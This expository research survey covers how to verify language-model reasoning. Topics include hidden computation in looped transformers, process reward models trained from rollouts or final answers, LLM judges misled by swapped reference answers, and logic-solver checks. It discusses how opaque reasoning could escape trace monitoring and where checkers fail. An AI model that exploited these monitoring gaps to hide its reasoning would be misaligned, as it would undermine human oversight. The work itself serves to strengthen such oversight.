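Some newer designs let a model compute more before it writes each token. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model passes it through the same block of layers several times without turning the intermediate results into text. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong incentive to adopt the design.

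OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers there replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several of the critics Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doubts that looping poses a special problem, because reusing layers doesn't suppress the written trace. It may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but so would making the model larger. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that the number of useful loops per token is probably limited, so the hidden reasoning can't grow indefinitely, but still describes the design as a step towards more opaque reasoning.

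The size of that step should be measurable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which builds on a concept from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting any of it into words. This estimate is an upper limit on hidden reasoning and doesn't show how much a model uses on a particular problem.

Cutting or rewording a trace doesn't directly change the computation inside the loops. If looping lets a model reach its answers earlier, truncation will change those answers less often. An unchanged answer then won't show whether the problem was easy for the model or the model did the hard part inside the loops.

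## Training a step checker from final-answer labels

Editing a trace can show that the answer depends on a step, but not whether the step is right. Process reward models (PRMs) are meant to judge whether each step is right, and they are trained on step labels. Deriving those labels from final answers is far cheaper than paying people to label the steps, but it changes what the labels mean.

### Labels from people

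The best-known human labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Labelers marked the steps of a model's solutions to competition problems as positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. To qualify, labelers had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Labelers could see the reference answer when they judged the steps.

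Because labels were expensive, the researchers mostly had people label solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong answers. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. As a result of this selection, only 14% of the labeled solutions end in a right answer, so the dataset can't contain many false positives.

Lightman and colleagues compared their PRM with an outcome reward model, which learns only to predict whether a whole response is right. For each of 234 recent exam questions, both models picked one of 100 responses. The PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%, while majority voting scored 61.3%.

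Another of their experiments shows that false positives hurt training. They trained small outcome models on identical solutions, labeled right or wrong by either the large PRM or the answer check. The PRM's labels worked noticeably better, and the PRM can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labelers with rollouts. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it N times, and compared each final answer with the reference. The step's hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Its soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. This method is often called Monte Carlo labeling because it estimates a probability by random sampling.

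Suppose a trace for the rolls problem begins with 4 × 6 = 26, and we sample eight rollouts from there. Five carry the mistake forward and answer 17, while three correct it and reach the right answer, 15. The soft label is 3/8. The hard label is 1, which marks the false step as good.

A correct first step in a hard problem can be labeled bad if all eight rollouts from it fail. When the model reaches the correct answer from that step only 10% of the time, this happens with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%.

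In general, if each rollout succeeds with probability v, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Marked good with 4 rollouts | Marked good with 8 rollouts | Marked good with 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 40% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The table has no column for whether the step is valid, because validity affects the label only by changing the chance that a rollout reaches the correct answer. More rollouts make a correct step in a hard problem more likely to be labeled correct, but they do the same for a wrong step that the model can recover from. Math-Shepherd's developers saw this when they labeled 160 steps of school mathematics by hand. Hard labels matched the manual labels 86% of the time with four rollouts, and less often with more.

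The rollouts measure the chance that a particular model will finish correctly from a particular point. Math-Shepherd explicitly defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. A model that is better at catching its own mistakes will therefore give wrong steps higher scores. And because only the final answer counts, a rollout that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still a success.

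Rollouts cost less than human labellers but still take a lot of computation. Labelling ten steps with eight rollouts each takes 80 rollouts per solution. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that collecting labels this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that needs fewer rollouts. It tests a step near the middle, then repeats in the earlier or later half depending on the result, and finds the first bad step among ten in about four tests. But this relies on rollouts continuing to fail after the first error, so a recoverable error can send the search to the wrong half.

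### How well rollout labels work

Testing whether a PRM detects bad steps requires solutions whose errors are already marked. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems ranging from school mathematics (GSM8K) to olympiads (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The experts never reached agreement on about 30% of solutions, which were dropped. They worked with reference solutions because they hesitated too much on the hard problems without them.

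A checker has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that passes every solution scores 0. If it finds the first error in 40% of flawed solutions and passes 95% of sound ones, it scores 2 × 40 × 95 / (40 + 95), or about 56.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used this test to compare sources of labels. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models, as Zheng and colleagues do. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model and also had each one pick the best of eight responses on seven other benchmarks:

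| Source of step labels | Labeled solutions | Picks with right answers | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's dataset) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (the Qwen team's dataset) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A judge model that read the steps | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The checker trained on human labels was much better at finding errors than the other three, even though it had the fewest labels. The four checkers differed little at picking answers, and none beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The checker trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels picked answers slightly better than the one trained on human labels, so a test of picking alone would have favored the rollout labels.

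The rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts beat the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained PRM found the first error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and passed 41.3% of sound ones, compared with 35.7% and 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. The low pass rate is what we would expect if many correct steps in hard problems were labeled incorrect because all eight of their rollouts failed.

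When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight rollouts to succeed before labeling a step good, the PRM got worse on both tests. It improved when they kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge model agreed on the location of the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well on ProcessBench as training on all the judge's labels. The PRMs they released, which use this filter on a larger dataset, score 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

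Zhang and colleagues also found that four PRMs from other developers gave their lowest score to the last step in over 40% of responses. The last step usually states the answer, so these step checkers seem to have largely become answer checkers.

### Getting step scores without step labels

An implicit PRM learns only from final-answer labels and gets its step scores by arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues start with two copies of a language model and keep one fixed as a reference. They train the other so that

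r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

is high when response y has a right answer and low when it has a wrong one. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give the response, and β is a constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so r(y) splits into a sum with one term per step. That term is the step's score. If training doubled the probability of a step, the step scores β log 2. If training halved it, the step scores −β log 2.

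Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step t, which they call q_t, satisfies

q_t = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where the average E is over the ways the reference model might continue. This puts q_t somewhere between the average and the highest reward among those continuations. So an implicit PRM, like a rollout label, scores a step by what may follow it. There is also a catch in the proof. The average is over the reward the model has learned, which may be wrong for continuations unlike any in training.

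Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that final answers only loosely constrain the individual scores. If response A should total 2, its two steps could score 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. All three fit the label equally well, and the model may learn one that rewards formatting. They instead train the score at every point in a response to predict the final result. With a very small model, this raised F1 on ProcessBench from 25.4 to 39.1.

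Gao and colleagues note that labelling every point with the final result is not a claim that the steps before it are right. In the rolls problem, everything in response A and the only step of response B would get good labels, while the correct first step of response C would get a bad one. Over many responses, these labels average out to the chance of success, which rollouts also measure. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found a large advantage for real step labels on ProcessBench, and a very low F1 for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels.

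### Rewarding only the verdict on the answer

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, let the checker reason in writing before it judges. Their method, TIPS, works like this:

1. The checker reads a problem and a solution split into steps. It doesn't see the reference answer.
2. It writes a trace of its own, in which it can go through the steps.
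3. It gives each step a verdict of 1 or 0, and then gives a verdict on the final answer.
4. It earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. The step verdicts don't affect the reward.
5. Training compares several attempts at the same solution. Each attempt's reward minus the group's average determines how strongly training reinforces everything in that attempt, including the step verdicts.

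Suppose the checker makes four attempts at response C, which ends with 24 − 9 = 14. Three attempts correctly reject the answer and one accepts it. The average reward is 0.75, so training reinforces each of the three with weight 0.25 and discourages the other with weight −0.75. An attempt that noticed the bad subtraction was more likely to reject the answer, so training should favour checking the steps even though nobody has labelled them.

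Fan and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 3,200 solutions with final-answer labels. These are the average F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Checker | Labels used in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 final-answer labels | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 final-answer labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | none | 63.8 |
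| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SCAN | rollouts | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with AutoPSV | 197,000 final-answer labels | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct as an implicit PRM | 197,000 final-answer labels | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | rollouts and a judge model | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | none | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted | none | 79.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted | none | 87.9 |

(*SCAN* (2025) is a method for reducing the noise in rollout labels. AutoPSV trains a model to predict the final result from partial solutions and turns its predictions into step labels.)

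The 4-billion-parameter model beat every trained PRM in the comparison, including one 18 times its size. It didn't beat o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model that wasn't trained for this task. AutoPSV and the implicit PRM had about 60 times as many labels and did far worse, so the number of labels can't explain the result.

The gain seems to depend on the model writing out its reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct output its verdicts without a reasoning trace, the same training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9. To test whether the model had simply become better at mathematics, they also trained it to solve problems, and its F1 fell slightly, to 62.8. Part of the gain could still come from practice with the checking format, which TIPS provides and the solver training doesn't.

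Two annotators with doctoral-level training reviewed the Instruct version's feedback on 60 solutions. The feedback located the first error in 47 and explained it accurately in 38 of those. In the other nine, roughly a fifth of the 47, it pointed to the right step but gave a wrong reason.

TIPS doesn't always work. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on final answers rose quickly, but the F1 peaked early and then fell. The model had apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without learning where the error was. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy on final answers levels off and the checker's responses start to get shorter, since both can be tracked without step labels. The gains were smaller for agents, which search the web or use software tools. The share of first errors located rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average. The gains may have been smaller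 because an agent can fail by leaving out an action, in which case there is no single wrong step to find.

### What the bound guarantees

Fan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the checker to check steps. Let D be whether the solution's final answer is right, and Y the true labels of its steps. Let R be the checker's internal representation after reading the solution, and Z the trace it then writes. Let P_e be the probability that the checker's verdict on the final answer is wrong. Fan and colleagues aim to show that Z contains information about Y that R does not.

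We start with what the trace adds about the answer:

I(Z;D|R) = H(D|R) − H(D|R,Z).

The verdict is computed from R and Z, so someone who knows both is at least as certain about D as someone who knows only the verdict. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, the uncertainty left after a verdict that is wrong with probability P_e is at most H_b(P_e), where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). So

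I(Z;D|R) ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P_e).

Next we have to get from the answer to the steps. Information about the answer is also information about the steps, except for the part that the steps leave open. That part is at most H(D|Y,R), which gives

I(Z;Y|R) ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D|Y,R).

Suppose 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the answer remain after the checker reads the solution, its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, and 0.2 bits would remain even if we knew every step label. The binary entropy H_b(0.1) is 0.47 bits, so the trace contains at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.23 bits of information about the steps.

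H(D|R) is small when the checker can tell whether the answer is right without examining the steps. H_b(P_e) is large when the checker's verdicts are still inaccurate after training. H(D|Y,R) is large when a solution's steps don't settle whether its answer is right. False positives, which are flawed solutions with right answers, raise this term because a flaw in the steps no longer guarantees a wrong answer.

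For example, suppose half of all solutions are flawed, the first reading gives no information about the answer, and the verdicts are again wrong 10% of the time. Suppose also that the step labels give no information about which flawed solutions reach right answers.

| Flawed solutions with right answers | Uncertainty about the answer | Left over once the steps are known | Guaranteed information about the steps |
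|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 bits | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| 10% | 0.99 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.29 bits |
| one third | 0.92 bits | 0.46 bits | none |

A third is a realistic figure. Puduppully and colleagues found about that rate for invalid traces on iGSM, and 34% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench have right answers. TIPS still scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH, so a checker can learn a great deal even where the bound guarantees little or nothing, for reasons the theory doesn't explain.

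Even a large guarantee would not mean that the checker can find errors. A checker could solve the rolls problem itself, get 15, see that response C's answer is 14, and write "this is wrong". Its trace contains information about the steps, since at least one of them must be bad, but the checker has not examined any of them.

The reward also doesn't encourage the checker to detect false positives. If the checker marks response B's answer as wrong because the response never uses the number of trays, it loses the reward. It could instead mark the step as bad and the answer as right, but it would get the same reward for approving both.

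### Scoring a trace from its answer

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trains a second model to work in the opposite direction. An ordinary model reads a problem and writes a trace and then an answer. The inverse model reads the problem and the answer and predicts the trace. Korman mainly uses it to write new traces for training, but it can also score existing ones. The score is

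(1/n) log q(trace | problem, answer),

where q is the probability that the inverse model gives the trace and n is its length in tokens. The answer here is whatever the ordinary model gave, so scoring needs no reference answer.

The inverse model learns from traces that led to right answers. Training on those alone failed, because the model tended to ignore the answer it was given. Korman therefore added a penalty that applies unless right-answer traces score higher than wrong-answer traces by a set margin.

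Korman tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter model by picking one of 32 responses to each problem, using only problems with both right and wrong responses. On Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target, the inverse model picked a right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. On GSM8K, the figures were 76.5% and 75.4%, a difference within the noise. The inverse model did better than voting on the GSM8K problems where most responses were wrong, at 38.3% against 19.3%, but slightly worse where most were right.

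Countdown is an unusually favourable case because its answer is a complete calculation, such as (8 − 2) × 4 + 1, which contains most of the reasoning and can be checked with simple arithmetic. A GSM8K answer is a single number, as are the answers to most problems where the reasoning is in doubt.

The method also gives one score for the whole trace, so it can't locate an error. Its training examples count as good whenever the answer is right, even if the reasoning is flawed. A high score therefore means that a trace resembles those the model writes when it answers correctly. This is some evidence that the reasoning is valid, but it can't reveal a bad argument that often leads the model to the right answer.

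### How to test a step checker

Picking the best of several responses is a poor test of a step checker because the score depends on final answers. TIPS raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on ProcessBench by 25 points, but raised its score for picking responses only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

Locating the first error is a better test. It has to be the first because steps after an error are hard to judge. If a trace gets 26 rolls instead of 24 and then correctly subtracts 9, it is unclear whether the subtraction step should count as correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this question by labelling whether everything up to a given step is free of errors.

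The checker and the benchmark used to test it also need the same definition of an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a checker trained to flag the first step that isn't justified, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. During training, the number of flags that were too early by ProcessBench's definition rose from 158 to 379. The difference in definitions may explain this rise, but confirming that would require an audit of the early flags.

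Flawed solutions with right answers should have their own score. Among the right answers in ProcessBench, the experts found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The usual score pools these false positives with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues report how often PRMs located the error in false positives, and from their figures we can work out the rate for wrong answers. Each cell gives wrong answers first and false positives after the slash:

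| Labels used in training | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's dataset) | 21% / 10% | 8% / 4% | 5% / 1% |
| Final answers (EurusPRM-Stage1, an implicit PRM) | 35% / 26% | 25% / 20% | 23% / 20% |
| People (PRM800K) | 48% / 50% | 37% / 32% | 31% / 28% |
| Rollouts and a judge model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 68% / 68% | 58% / 48% | 55% / 56% |

The PRM trained on rollouts was at most about half as good at finding errors in solutions with right answers as in solutions with wrong ones. The implicit PRM also did worse on these false positives in every column. For the other two PRMs, the gap is small or absent except on OlympiadBench. We would expect this pattern if labels derived from answers teach a checker to overlook errors that don't change the answer. But four PRMs are too few to confirm this, and with 94 false positives in the MATH set, a rate near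 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fan and colleagues report only pooled scores for TIPS, so we don't know how its score of 85.2 splits between solutions with right answers and those with wrong ones.

We can also use the separate figures to calculate how much more likely a right answer is to have sound reasoning if a checker passes it. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed 358 of the 406 right answers with sound reasoning and located the error in 72 of the 94 with flawed reasoning, so it passed at most 22 flawed solutions. The reasoning was therefore sound in at least 94% of the right answers it passed, compared with 81% of all right answers. On Omni-MATH, the same calculation gives at least 67%, compared with 48%, but the checker rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions.

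## Checking the argument itself with people, models and proof checkers

A person or a model that reads a reasoning trace can find a flaw even when the final answer is right. But a judge that also sees the reference answer can score well without following the argument, because a wrong answer already shows that something went wrong. A good test of a judge has to separate the ability to find flaws in the argument from the ability to notice a wrong answer.

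### Reading the argument or comparing answers

In a physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, producing 237 traces. The researchers excluded multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses rarer. They didn't plant errors, because planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make.

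Each trace needed two labels: whether the final answer was correct, and which step, if any, contained the first false claim. Physicists labelled 174 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels and produced its own, and Claude gave a final verdict. The lead author then settled disagreements between the physicists and the models without seeing which side had proposed each label.

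The two sides agreed 79% of the time on whether a trace contained an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. The annotators in the pilot had similar trouble agreeing on a step, so a judge that names a different step from the label may have a defensible reason.

In the final labels, 130 traces were sound and had correct answers, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 were false positives. Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the traces with different amounts of information:

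| What the judge saw besides the problem and the trace | Balanced accuracy | Flawed traces where it named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answer-blind) | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| The reference answer, described as unverified | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| The reference answer, described as correct | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Its own answer-blind verdict, then the correct answer | 78.3% | 41.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: flawed traces that the judge flags and sound traces that it passes. Guessing gives 50%.

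The rise from 63.7% to 79.6% may not reflect better checking of the reasoning, because a rule that flags a trace whenever its answer differs from the reference, without reading the steps, scores 88.8%. The rule catches all 83 traces with wrong answers, which make up 78% of the flawed traces, and passes all 130 sound traces. It misses every false positive, meaning every flawed trace with a correct answer.

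The judges improved only where this rule works. Given the correct answer, they flagged about 95% of the traces with wrong answers, up from about 65%. They flagged about 44% of the false positives, down from about 52%, although the instructions warned that a correct answer can follow a false step. There were only 24 false positives, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 3. The reference answer may have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much.

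We can use these averages to estimate what a judge adds to an answer check. Of the 154 correct answers, 84% had sound traces. An average answer-blind judge passed about 66% of the sound traces and 48% of the false positives, so about 88% of the correct answers it passed had sound traces. An average judge with the reference answer passed about 76% and 56%, which also gives about 88%. Judges who saw the answer therefore rejected fewer sound traces, but the traces they passed were no more likely to be sound.

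Individual judges varied widely around these averages. Without the reference answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed traces and passed 96% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97% of the flawed traces but passed only 8% of the sound ones, because it flagged nearly everything. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) suggests that weaker models struggle because judging a chain of reasoning means verifying many steps and the links between them, which usually takes more ability than judging an answer.

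Judges did slightly worse when they saw the trace one step at a time, with a balanced accuracy of 61.4%. This matters for stopping a model before it reaches a conclusion. However, the judges also had to decide separately at every step, which gave them more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Swapping the reference answer

Traces with wrong answers may contain more obvious errors than false positives do. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues ran a test with seven of the eight judges in which they kept each trace the same and changed only the answer they described as correct.

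The researchers took 82 traces with wrong answers and told the judges that those answers were correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the judges had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge with no reference answer had named the exact step where the reasoning went wrong. The judges passed 98 of these when told that the wrong answer was correct, but only 2 when given the true answer.

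The researchers then took 50 sound traces and gave the judges another model's wrong answer to the same question. The flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge marked a step before the conclusion as wrong, even though the reasoning was sound.

False reference answers also misled stronger judges. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the traces with wrong answers when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when it was given a false reference that matched the trace's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

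A judge can reasonably defer to an answer that it has been told is correct, because a right answer is some evidence of sound reasoning. But the judge's score then mixes two abilities. Real reference answers are also sometimes wrong, as they were for 16 of the 99 physics questions, and a model that reproduces a wrong one gets the same protection as the traces in the first experiment.

Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing judges without showing them the reference answer, reporting results for false positives and wrong answers separately, and scoring whether judges locate the error. Another easy test is to swap the reference answer while leaving the trace unchanged. If the verdict often changes, the judge is relying heavily on the answer.

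An answer-blind judge can still solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the one in the trace. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a set-up that also deletes the trace's final answer before judging. This doesn't fully prevent the comparison, because the answer may also appear earlier in the trace.

### How serious were the missed errors?

The 24 false positives were mostly mild. Eight contained an error that the model later repaired or that was part of an abandoned attempt. Seven made a false side claim that the answer didn't need, and seven had a numerical or algebraic slip that left the result unchanged. Only two failed to support their answers.

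In one of those two, the question was which parameter of a violin changes when a player fits a mute to the bridge, and in which direction. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The intended parameter was the resonance frequency, which also goes down, so the answer was right.

If only broken arguments counted as flaws, 2 of the 154 correct answers would be false positives, instead of 24. Missing a harmless side claim is less worrying than missing a broken argument, but two broken arguments are too few to show how well judges detect them.

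The labels are also uncertain. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24, and the people and models who labelled the traces could see the reference answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors behind correct answers. The answer-swapping experiment uses none of these 24 traces, so it is the stronger evidence that judges rely on conclusions.

### Certifying some answers and declining the rest

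In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that either certifies an answer or declines to rule on it. One model rewrites a solution as small steps, each justified by a calculation, a citation or a fact given in the problem. Other models judge the steps. A filter can overrule objections it classifies as pedantic, and the system can repair a rejected argument and try again.

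These are the results for the researchers' main set-up, which used small open-weight models:

| Questions | First answers that were correct | Attempts certified | Certified answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

The certified answers were much more accurate on the two harder sets, though the AIME figure is based on only 19 certified answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 had little room to improve, and the system gave up 13% of attempts to gain less than 2 points.

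Checking also uses many tokens. The system wrote about 45,000 per GPQA problem, roughly as many as 8.5 ordinary attempts. Gupta and colleagues compared this with making eight attempts and answering only when all eight agreed. That method also covered 35% of the problems, and 82.9% of its answers were correct. Certification scored 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8 to +19, so it is unclear which method selects better answers. With 30 attempts, requiring agreement among all those that produced an answer covered 41% of problems with 92.7% correct, using about 1.6 times the system's total tokens.

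A decline often gives no information about the argument. In a separate diagnostic run, 67 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge. In 52 of these, the rewriting model failed to produce steps in a valid form, and in the other 15, it rejected the solution. Many attempts in the main experiments also ended because the system stalled.

Someone who only wants correct answers may therefore do as well by voting. Certification also returns an argument, so its value depends on whether that argument is sound. An answer-blind model from the GPT family read all 105 certified GPQA arguments and accepted 68% of them, while 88% had correct answers. It rejected 25 arguments whose answers were correct.

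The auditor may have been wrong in some of those cases. It received a shortened version of each argument, and no person or proof checker determined whether its judgments were correct. Smaller open-weight auditors accepted about 89% to 94% of the arguments, but agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. A certificate also applies to the rewritten argument, which may be better or worse than the original trace.

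An added assumption is an easily spotted sign that an answer may be wrong. When the system certified an argument without adding any assumptions, 52 of 54 answers were correct, compared with 40 of 51 when it had to accept an extra convention, such as a choice of units.

### Condensing the trace before checking it

Long traces contain dead ends and repeated calculations that make errors hard to find. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) have a model condense each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. A trained checker then looks for the first error in the condensed version. The condensed solutions are also easier for people to label. Experts labelled over 40,000 of them for training, mainly those on which the current checker's verdicts varied most.

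On the researchers' own benchmark, the checker gave the right verdict, including the exact step of any error, on 71.9% of solutions when it didn't have the reference answer and 78.9% when it did. On ProcessBench, the reference answer made no real difference (80.9% without it, 80.1% with it). These scores combine false positives with wrong answers, so they don't show which errors the reference answer helped the checker find.

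Wu and colleagues also ran the checker on 674,000 mathematics solutions from a public training dataset that had been filtered only by final answer. They ran it eight times on each solution and flagged the 8.0% in which it reported an error at least six times. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed a problem in 44. That implies that about 7.0% of the solutions are flawed, plus any that the checker missed.

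Two of the six mistaken flags were on sound solutions whose summaries had introduced gaps in the logic. A summary could also repair a flawed argument without indicating the change, and the review would have missed this because it covered only flagged solutions. Condensing also removes abandoned attempts. In a third of the false positives in the physics study, the error was in such an attempt or in a claim that the model later corrected, so many of these would probably look sound after condensing. Condensing therefore helps with judging the final argument but not with finding every false claim in the trace.

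### How the format affects human readers

Reorganising a trace might also help people check it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants. GPT-5 wrote solutions in each format for problems in school mathematics, factual question-answering and logic. The researchers kept 27 problems where all six solutions reached the correct answer. For nine of these problems, they planted a single error in some of the solutions.

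Each participant looked for errors in all six solutions to one problem, some altered and some not. In the table, a false alarm means that a participant reported an error in an unaltered solution.

| Format | Participants who preferred it | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Trace from a majority vote, with the level of agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
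| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plan followed by its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People located errors best in the ordinary trace, although slightly more of them preferred a plan. Of the 50 people, 13 (26%) preferred the plan and 11 (22%) preferred the ordinary trace, and a difference of two people is weak evidence of a preference.

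The difference in false-alarm rates could also easily be due to chance. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent 2 false alarms in 26 and 5 in 24. Participants located the error in about 21 of 22 ordinary traces and 12 of 21 plans, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

The format may not have caused that gap. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the solutions could also differ in length, detail and reasoning. Participants could also compare an altered solution with unaltered ones to the same problem. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, the subproblems and the template, so those two had a different mix of errors from the rest.

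In a stricter test, researchers would rewrite a single trace in several formats, check that the content stayed the same, and show each person only one version. They would also use errors that models made themselves.

### Translating steps into logic

A logic solver is a program that can prove that one formal statement follows from others. It doesn't defer to a reference answer, but somebody has to translate the trace into formal statements first. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, use a language model for the translation:

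1. The model translates a step of the trace into a logical formula.
2. The solver tests whether the formula follows from what it has already accepted, or contradicts it.
3. If neither is true, the model looks for missing premises in the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tries again.
4. A second model can review those premises.

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and under a rule in a document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits. One step in the trace is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This follows from the birth year only once the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The next step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. This isn't stated in the document, but the solver can derive it from the rule about children under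 21. It then follows that Charlie qualifies.

The example also shows that the solver's verdict depends on the exact premise. Feng and colleagues say that the method would report a contradiction if the trace had claimed that Charlie was at most 15. But the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, so Charlie could still be 15. The solver would report the claim as unsupported, and would report a contradiction only if a premise implied that Charlie was older than 15.

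Most traces don't pass. A step may contradict earlier ones, lack support or resist translation.

| Questions | All answers that were correct | Traces that passed | Answers correct among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial logic problems) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |

A pass is good evidence of a correct answer on the logic problems but only slight evidence in biomedicine. These figures are again based on final answers, so they don't show how many passing traces were valid. The premises are also a weak point. In tax law, the reviewing model rated 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable, and the solver treats the other 16% as true unless they are removed.

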